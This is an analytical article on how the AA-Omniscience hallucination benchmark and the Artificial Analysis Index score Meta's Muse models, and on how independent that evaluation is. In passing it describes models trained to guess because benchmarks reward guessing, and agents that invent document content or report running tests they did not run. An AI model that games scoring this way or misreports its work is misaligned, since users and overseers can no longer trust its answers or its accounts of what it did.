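| Not attempted | Declines, or asks for more information | The model replies that it is not certain |

"Partially correct" is a narrow category. Version numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect if the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a program. An "I don't know" followed by the names of two possible people, one of them correct, counts as "not attempted".

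Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test with version 5 of the Index. It removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and added some new ones, cutting the set to 3,000. Scores fell by two points on average, so small differences between scores on the two versions mean little.

### Three scores from four grades

The four grades produce three scores:

accuracy = correct / all questions

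hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The net score, which Artificial Analysis used to call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. On all three scores, a partially correct answer has the same effect as declining to answer.

Jackson and colleagues base the penalty for wrong answers on an argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025). Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and declining to answer earns nothing, so a model should always guess. Developers who train their models to do well on these tests therefore train them to guess.

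With a one-point penalty, a guess that has probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 50%. Artificial Analysis (2025) limited the argument to factual knowledge when it launched the test. In coding, for example, an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

The size of the penalty is a choice, and a penalty of half a point would make guessing worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above one third. Jackson and colleagues suggest this as a possible change because a model that declines every question scores 0 under the present rule, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

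### What Muse Ember's 17.4% means

Muse Ember answered 21.1% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 17.4% of the remaining 78.9%, or 13.7% of all questions. It declined to answer 64% of all questions. The other 1% or so must be partially correct answers.

The table compares Muse Ember with three other models on version 1.1. The "error share" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of right and wrong answers, which is roughly the chance that an answer the model gives is false.

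| Model (effort) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Error share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (max) | 21.1% | 17.4% | 14% | 39% | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 34.7% | About 35% | 23% | 40% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | About 69% | 22% | 24% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | About 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% | 54 |

Artificial Analysis published two figures for each model, and the others can be calculated from those using the formulas. For Haiku, it gave the accuracy and said Muse Ember's hallucination rate was half of Haiku's. The figures for Fable 5.1 and Carbon come from Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard.

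Muse Ember's hallucination rate is half of Haiku's because it answers fewer questions, but the two models' answers are about equally reliable. Fable 5.1's rate is four times Muse Ember's, yet its answers are much more likely to be true. It answers many more questions correctly, and the rate leaves out correct answers.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also wrongly defines the rate as the share of all answers that are wrong. It reports a rate of 88% and an accuracy of 54%, which can't both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%. Under the correct definition, a rate of 88% means the model was wrong on about 40% of the questions.

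Question difficulty also affects the rate only indirectly, through how many questions the model gets wrong or declines. A model might answer 95% of everyday questions correctly. If its hallucination rate were still 17.4%, it would give wrong answers to less than 1% of those everyday questions.

### The fall from 73% to 28%

Artificial Analysis reported in July that Meta's first Muse Spark had a much higher hallucination rate, at 73%. The rate fell sharply with each of the next two versions, but accuracy did not improve.

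| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partially correct | Error share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 45% | 73% | 40% | 15% | 47% | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | 41% | 38% | 22% | 37% | 35% | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | 38% | 28% | 17% | 45% | 31% | 22 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 44% | About 34% | 19% | 37% | 30% | 25 |

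The accuracy, the net score and the first three hallucination rates are Artificial Analysis's own figures. The rest is calculated from them.

Artificial Analysis attributed the first two improvements to abstention, and the table supports this. The model declined or only partially answered 45% of questions, up from 15%. The first Muse Spark was wrong almost as often as it was right, while Muse Spark 1.2 was right more than twice as often as it was wrong. Its answers had become more reliable, but the error share fell by only about a third, while the hallucination rate fell by more than 60%.

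The newer versions were selective about which questions they declined to answer. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, wrong answers fell by 18 per 100 questions and correct answers by only four, whereas random declining would have removed slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. Version 1.2 was less selective, with about five fewer wrong answers and three fewer correct ones, but this was still better than chance. Meta had therefore made its models better at declining questions they would have answered wrongly, which is an improvement even though it didn't add to their factual knowledge.

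Artificial Analysis's published attempt rate for Muse Spark 1.2 is harder to reconcile with the other figures. It was 67%, but the correct and wrong answers add up to only 55%. The figures agree only if the grader marked the other 12% as partially correct, which is a lot for such a narrow category and far more than Muse Ember's 1%. For version 1.1, the published attempt rate of 82% would require 19% of answers to be partially correct. The table avoids this problem by counting partially correct and declined answers together.

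The grader may have been the cause. After Artificial Analysis changed graders in August, it listed the same model's accuracy as 45% instead of 38%. If the old grader marked many acceptable answers as only partially correct, that would explain both the missing 12% and the seven-point gain.

If all seven points came from such answers, the new grader would also have raised the model's hallucination rate from 28% to about 32%, even though the number of wrong answers stayed the same. The estimated 34% for Muse Spark 1.3 is therefore not clear evidence that Meta's progress had reversed. At xhigh effort, version 1.3 declined to answer more often than its predecessor and had a lower hallucination rate, but its accuracy was three points lower.

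Muse Glimmer, a small open-weights model that Meta released in August, did not follow the trend. It had a hallucination rate of 82% and a net score of −33, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Its accuracy was in line with that of similar models, so the problem was how often it guessed. Qwen3.6 27B, a slightly smaller model, had a rate of 49%. The rate also varied widely between Meta's two August models.

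### The October results

Before the Muse Wonder launch, Meta was well behind the leaders on this test. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis gave net scores of 44 to GPT-6 Astra, 43 to Claude Fable 5.1, and 25 to Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at max effort.

On version 1.1, which followed two weeks after the launch, the leaders on each measure were:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
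| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Neither Muse Wonder model appears in any of these places. Muse Wonder therefore has a net score of at most 46, an accuracy of at most 66% and a hallucination rate of at least 14%. The same limits apply to Muse Wonder Full if the leaderboard includes it.

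Within these limits, models with the same hallucination rate can have very different net scores. At a rate of 20%, for example, a model that answers 30% of the questions correctly has a net score of 16, and one that answers 55% correctly has a net score of 46. A low hallucination rate for Muse Wonder would therefore be hard to interpret without its accuracy.

Meta attributes the new models' gains to larger base models, and accuracy is also a better check on that explanation than the hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. If Muse Wonder's accuracy is well above Muse Spark 1.3's 44%, that would fit Meta's explanation. A lower hallucination rate could come from changes in later training alone.

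### Whether a lower rate means a more truthful model

The hallucination rate can move in the wrong direction. The table starts with a hypothetical model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, 30 wrong and declines to answer 30, then shows three ways its behavior could change.

| Change | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 10 |
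| Declines 15 questions it used to get wrong | 40 | 15 | 45 | 25% | 25 |
| Declines 15 questions it used to get right | 25 | 30 | 45 | 40% | −5 |
| Learns 20 answers it used to decline | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30 |

In the first change, the rate falls because the model makes fewer false statements. In the second, it falls even though the model makes as many false statements and fewer true ones. In the third, it rises even though the only difference is that the model knows more. The net score rises in the first and third changes and falls in the second, as it should.

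In practice, too, the models with low hallucination rates are often not the ones with high net scores. On the original question set, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Artificial Analysis wrote in June that Claude Fable 5 had achieved the highest net score so far through its accuracy, not a low hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate on version 1.1, but its net score is no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so it cannot have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

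The rate is more informative when two models have the same accuracy. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 at high effort and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions.

The value of abstention to a user depends largely on what happens after the model declines. In the test, nothing happens, but many real applications let a model search the web. Without search, Claude Haiku 5.5 answers 35% of questions correctly and Muse Ember 21%. Suppose each model looked up every question it would otherwise have declined, and always found the right answer. The only errors left would be wrong answers given from memory, so Muse Ember would be right about 86% of the time and Haiku about 77%.

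Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for models that have little knowledge but rarely guess. For example, they think Claude 4.5 Haiku, with an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, may suit work with external tools. But they also argue that a model still needs its own knowledge even when it can search. A model that doesn't recognize an acronym may search for the wrong thing, and looking up every fact takes time and money.

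Muse Wonder may also guess more often in ordinary use than in the test, because models in the test are explicitly told that declining is better than being wrong, and most people don't include that instruction when they ask a question.

AA-Omniscience also covers only one kind of hallucination, the false recall of facts. It doesn't test whether an agent invents a clause in a contract it has just read, or reports that it ran a test when it didn't. Artificial Analysis checks for unsupported claims like the invented clause in a separate test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, which gives no credit to a document containing a material claim that its sources don't support. Meta built the Muse Wonder models for agent work, so their users have at least as much reason to care about both of these errors as about false recall.

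### What the rate adds to the Index

In version 5 of the Index, with both rates written as fractions, AA-Omniscience adds

points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

The second part is the model's non-hallucination score. If the hallucination rate falls by 20 percentage points and accuracy stays the same, the Index rises by one point, which equals the October gap between Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.1. A model could also gain that point by raising its accuracy by ten percentage points, which is probably much harder.

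When abstention also lowers accuracy, it offsets part of the gain. In July, accuracy had a weight of 8% and non-hallucination 4%. Muse Spark 1.1's lower hallucination rate added 1.4 points and its lower accuracy subtracted 0.3, so this test contributed about 1.1 of the eight points Meta gained that month. By the same calculation, the test contributed only 0.2 of the three points Muse Spark 1.2 gained in August.

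The formula gives models a lot of credit for declining to answer. A model that declined every question would get all five points for non-hallucination. By comparison, Muse Ember gets 6.2 points for both parts together, Claude Haiku 5.5 gets 6.7, and Fable 5.1 gets 8.4. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 10.3 despite its lower accuracy because it is rarely wrong.

If a model has high accuracy and a high hallucination rate, learning more answers may not raise its Index score. Suppose a model with Fable 5.1's results learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined to answer. Its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the Index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, because wrong answers would make up 22 of every 31 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 22 of every 32. That would lower the Index by 0.11 points, canceling the gain.

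## In what sense the evaluation was independent

The evaluation was independent in that Artificial Analysis chose the tests behind the scores of 52 and 56 before Meta released either model, and ran them itself. But Meta almost certainly gave Artificial Analysis early access to Muse Wonder Full, and no outsider can rerun the whole set of tests.

| Question | Muse Wonder | Muse Wonder Full |
|---|---|---|
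| Who ran the tests? | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |
| Who chose them? | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |
| Who supplied access? | Meta, through an API open to any developer | Meta, probably through a private connection |
| Who pays the tester? | Businesses and AI developers, but not for a place in the ranking | The same |
| Can outsiders repeat the result? | Only on the public tests | Not with the same setup |

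### Who ran the tests and who chose them

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023. In a January 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, they said they ran every test themselves because AI developers all prompted their models differently. Hill-Smith gave Google as an extreme case. He said it wrote 32 worked examples for each topic on the exam-style test MMLU because it wanted a score that put Gemini 1.0 Ultra ahead of GPT-4.

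Artificial Analysis gives models plain instructions without examples and tests them all under the same conditions. It tries not to penalize valid answers that come in an unexpected form, and it publishes its prompts and grading criteria. Developers still have a little influence, because Artificial Analysis uses their recommended temperature if they provide one.

The tests and weights used for the October scores dated from early September, more than a month before Meta's launch. By then, Artificial Analysis had been working on version 5 for months. It could have delayed that version to please Meta, but released it two weeks after the launch, and Muse Wonder's score fell by eight points.

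Other companies with their own interests wrote some of the tests. GDPval-AA, worth 10% of the October Index, is a version of a test that OpenAI designed. GDP.pdf, the test on which Muse Wonder Full did best, is worth another 10%. It comes from Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. A developer could therefore buy practice material from the company that wrote the test, without either doing anything improper.

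### How Artificial Analysis got access

Meta had given Artificial Analysis access before several earlier releases, beginning with the first Muse Spark in April. In July, Artificial Analysis wrote that it had "supported Meta with pre-release evaluation" of version 1.1. In August, Meta shared Muse Spark 1.2 and the small open-weights model Muse Glimmer before releasing them. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Spark 1.3 at max effort while only Meta's partners could use that setting.

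Meta's launch table is the best evidence that this happened again in October. In *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시*, a post on the Korean forum for the programming library PyTorch, Park (2026) checked the table against Meta's model card and developer documents. One of the table's 14 rows gives Intelligence Index scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 56 for Muse Wonder Full. Meta could not have calculated the 56 itself, because the Index includes private tests that Artificial Analysis runs. Unless Meta added the row later, Artificial Analysis had tested the model and Meta knew the result before the launch.

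The table also labels the model "Muse Wonder Full (max)", which supports the assumption that its score of 56 was measured at max effort, like Muse Wonder's 52.

It is less clear how Artificial Analysis connected to Muse Wonder Full, which has no public API. A private connection from Meta is more likely than access through Muse Code, because Muse Wonder Full has a rating on AA-Briefcase, a test that Artificial Analysis runs in its own harness, Stirrup. Muse Code is still possible, since Artificial Analysis later used it to run Muse Ember for a separate ranking of coding agents.

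Hill-Smith acknowledged in the interview that the model a developer provides through a private connection may not be the one customers get. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis has a "mystery shopper" policy, under which it opens accounts that developers can't trace to it and repeats its tests on the public service. Developers know about the policy, and Hill-Smith said none has objected because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat.

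Muse Wonder's score is straightforward to check because anyone can buy access to the API. Artificial Analysis could test Muse Wonder Full by buying a Muse Code subscription, but the model would then run in a different harness, so it would be hard to tell whether the model or the harness caused any change in the score.

Artificial Analysis also tested Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before its release, so early testing does not favor Meta over its main competitors. But any developer whose model is tested early can see the score before deciding how to present the model or whether to release it.

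### Who pays Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis's public website is free, and the founders say no one pays to appear on it. In January, the company had just over 20 employees and two main groups of customers. Businesses subscribe to standardized reports, for example on whether to lease chips or pay a supplier for each request. Other customers, including companies that build AI, pay for private benchmarking.

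This is a weaker conflict of interest than the one in credit rating, where a company that issues bonds usually pays for its own rating. Still, a developer that buys private benchmarking is a customer of the firm that publicly ranks it. The subscriptions give the firm an incentive to be impartial, because businesses have little reason to pay for rankings they don't trust.

Discounts from AI developers are another possible tie, since a full run of the Index on an expensive model can cost thousands of dollars. When the podcast's host asked whether developers discount these runs, the reply was "there is a mix". Latent Space's transcript attributes the reply to the host, but a second transcript of the interview attributes it to Hill-Smith, which makes more sense because the host had asked the question.

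Artificial Analysis also names its investors, and several have had ties to companies it ranks. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, whose program AI Grant funded Artificial Analysis early on, went to work on AI at Meta in 2025. Charlie Songhurst joined Meta's board that year. Another investor, Adam D'Angelo, has been a director of OpenAI.

Some of the commentary on Artificial Analysis also comes from its investors or their organizations. Shawn Wang, who hosted the Latent Space interview, is an investor. So is Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, which has published several articles about the Index. None of these investors has an obvious way to change a test score, but a reader who sees the word "independent" might not expect such connections.

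### Contamination, tuning and private tests

A model can get a misleading score even from an honest tester. Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Tuning to a test means training a model on tasks similar to those in the test, without using the actual questions.

The effect of contamination is simple to estimate. If a model can solve a share p of the tasks and has memorized the answers to a random share m, its score is

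score = p + m × (1 − p)

If a model could solve half the tasks on a public test and had memorized 10% of the answers, it would score 55% instead of 50%. Private tests made up about 45% of the October Index, by the same count that gives version 5 a 60% private share. Memorization on this scale across all the public tests would therefore have added almost three points in October, about as much as Muse Wonder Full's lead over Fable 5.1. It would add two points on version 5. The 50% and 10% figures are invented, and nothing in the October results shows that Meta's models had memorized answers.

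Version 5 is the first version in which private test sets or held-out answers account for most of the weighting. Keeping the questions secret gives better protection than withholding only the answers, because a developer can pay experts to solve published questions and then train a model on their solutions.

Even secret questions reach the developer's servers when someone tests the model, so the terms of service matter. According to Park, Meta does not train on what developers send to Muse Wonder through the API. Muse Code, the only public route to Muse Wonder Full, by default lets Meta use a subscriber's code and conversations to train future models in return for a higher usage limit. Subscribers can turn this off, but a tester who forgot to do so would be giving Meta any private questions they ran through Muse Code as training material.

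Some testers also require that a supplier keep no copy of their requests. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article from an automated news site, describes an attempt to test Muse Wonder under that condition, but the site's routing software blocked the request.

Keeping tests private gives only limited protection against developers tuning their models to them. Artificial Analysis publishes the Stirrup harness, the instructions it gives to models and graders, and a sample set of tasks for AA-Briefcase. Outsiders can use this material to inspect the method, but developers can also use it to prepare their models for the tests.

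Hill-Smith considers tuning a bigger problem than outright cheating. He says models have become exceptionally good at competition mathematics, but this has helped only somewhat with the coding work that people use them for. The only remedy he sees is to keep building new tests. Tuning can also be useful. If practice on office tasks makes a model better at real office work, it deserves the higher score.

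### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta has been in a dispute over a leaderboard before. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare the replies of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The rating, which put Meta in second place, was for an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released.

LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to human voters. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

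Meta said it experiments with many custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied separate claims that the company had trained on test questions, and attributed the uneven quality users noticed to software that still needed fixing. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

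Later that April, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of LMArena led by researchers at Cohere, one of Meta's smaller competitors. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. LMArena let developers test multiple variants privately and publish only the result they liked best.

Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if nobody cheats. If all 27 variants are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance, the highest rating will be about two standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 10 rating points, the developer gains about 20 points from selection alone. LMArena replied that it is not unfair treatment if one developer chooses to submit more variants than another.

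Early access or private benchmarking could in principle give developers the same opportunity on the Intelligence Index, but they would gain less from it. The founders said in January that they repeat tests until the Index is accurate to within about one point, with 95% confidence. That implies a standard error of about half a point, so picking the best of 27 equally capable variants would add only about one point. A gain of that size could hide the difference between Muse Wonder and Fable 5.1, but it would not explain Muse Wonder Full's three-point lead.

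Meta was also more open in the October launch than in the 2025 one. As with Llama 4, Meta's highest score on the Index belonged to a model most developers could not use. This time, Meta gave that model its own name, listed its scores separately and sold it to subscribers.

### Meta's own launch table

Meta chose the 14 results in its launch table: nine for personal and workplace agents, four for coding, and the Intelligence Index score, which it copied from Artificial Analysis. It also chose the competitors, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had tied with Muse Wonder Full on the Index.

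Meta describes the series as "state-of-the-art" on key benchmarks for agents, memory and coding. By Park's count, one of the two Muse Wonder models comes first in seven of the 14 rows and Opus 5.5 in six. Muse Wonder, the model developers can buy through the API, beats all three competitors in only four rows.

A direct comparison with Opus 5.5 is also close. The Stochastic Parrot counts eight wins and six losses for Muse Wonder Full, and five wins and nine losses for Muse Wonder. A fair coin tossed 14 times would land heads at least eight times about 40% of the time, so Muse Wonder Full's record does not show that it is the better model, even on tests that Meta selected. This is consistent with the Index, where Muse Wonder Full is two points behind Opus 5.5.

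MemoryBench, Meta's internal test of memory, is harder to assess. Muse Wonder scores 85.6, and Muse Wonder Full is almost level with it. The closest competitor, Opus 5.5, scores 81.5, just ahead of Astra, and Fable 5.1 comes last with 79.0. The test covers an ability that the Intelligence Index leaves out, so memory could be a real strength that Artificial Analysis would miss. The Stochastic Parrot notes that Meta's model card does not give the number of questions. If each question is marked right or wrong, the test would need roughly 630 questions for a 4.1-point lead to exceed the usual margin for chance.

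The Stochastic Parrot also gave its own short recall test to four models, including Opus 5.5 and Astra. All four answered all 24 questions correctly, so the test was too easy to rank them.

On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, Meta's figure can be compared with an outside one. The best Muse Wonder score in Meta's table is 57.5, but Park found Muse Wonder Full at 53.1 on the test's official leaderboard. The two figures may come from different harnesses or separate runs. Muse Wonder Full was first on both lists, but on the official one it led Claude Sonnet 5.5 by only 1.8 points. Meta's table omits Sonnet, so it doesn't show this narrow lead.

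The model card also covers safety. Park reports that Meta could not rule out that the models, without safeguards, would reach its "High" risk level in chemistry and biology. Meta therefore released them with filters and other protections. Filters can lower a benchmark score if they block harmless questions, but Artificial Analysis says blocked questions do not materially affect the Index.

### Results outside the Index

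Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Agent Index, which scores a model together with the coding tool that runs it. Its results for Meta's cheaper model, Muse Ember, show how much this pairing can matter:

| Model | Intelligence Index, version 5 | Coding tool | Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | Muse Code | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | Claude Code | 37 |
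| GPT-6 Luna (max) | – | Codex | 31 |

Muse Ember and Haiku tie on the Intelligence Index, and each wins one of the index's two coding tests. When each model runs in its own developer's tool, Muse Ember leads by nine points. Either Muse Code is a particularly good tool, or Meta has trained its models to work well in it, or both.

Muse Wonder Full may benefit in the same way. If so, the Index underestimates how well it codes for subscribers who use it in Muse Code. This could also help explain why Meta's coding results were strong even though both Muse Wonder models fell further behind Opus 5.5 on version 5 of the Index. But the evidence comes from a smaller model, and Meta's four coding tests may simply suit its models better than the ones Artificial Analysis chose.

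### Whether outsiders can repeat the scores

An outsider could repeat the Terminal-Bench 4.0 part of the work on Muse Wonder, because the benchmark, its harness and the number of attempts Artificial Analysis makes are all public. At Muse Wonder's apparent October average of $4.54 a task, all 198 attempts would cost about $900, or more if command-line jobs are longer than average. The result could still differ from the original by several points by chance alone.

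No one can repeat the whole Index without the private tests. The more Artificial Analysis relies on secret questions, the harder it is for developers to train on the test, but also the harder it is for anyone else to check the score. Outsiders had access to tests worth about 55% of the October Index, but only 40% of version 5.

Even the public tests are difficult to repeat for Muse Wonder Full. Meta's documentation states that choosing max effort for Muse Wonder in the API does not switch to Muse Wonder Full. An outsider would need a Muse Code plan at $50 a month or more, and the tests would run in Meta's tool instead of Artificial Analysis's harness. The results would show how well the model works for subscribers, but they would not confirm the score of 56.
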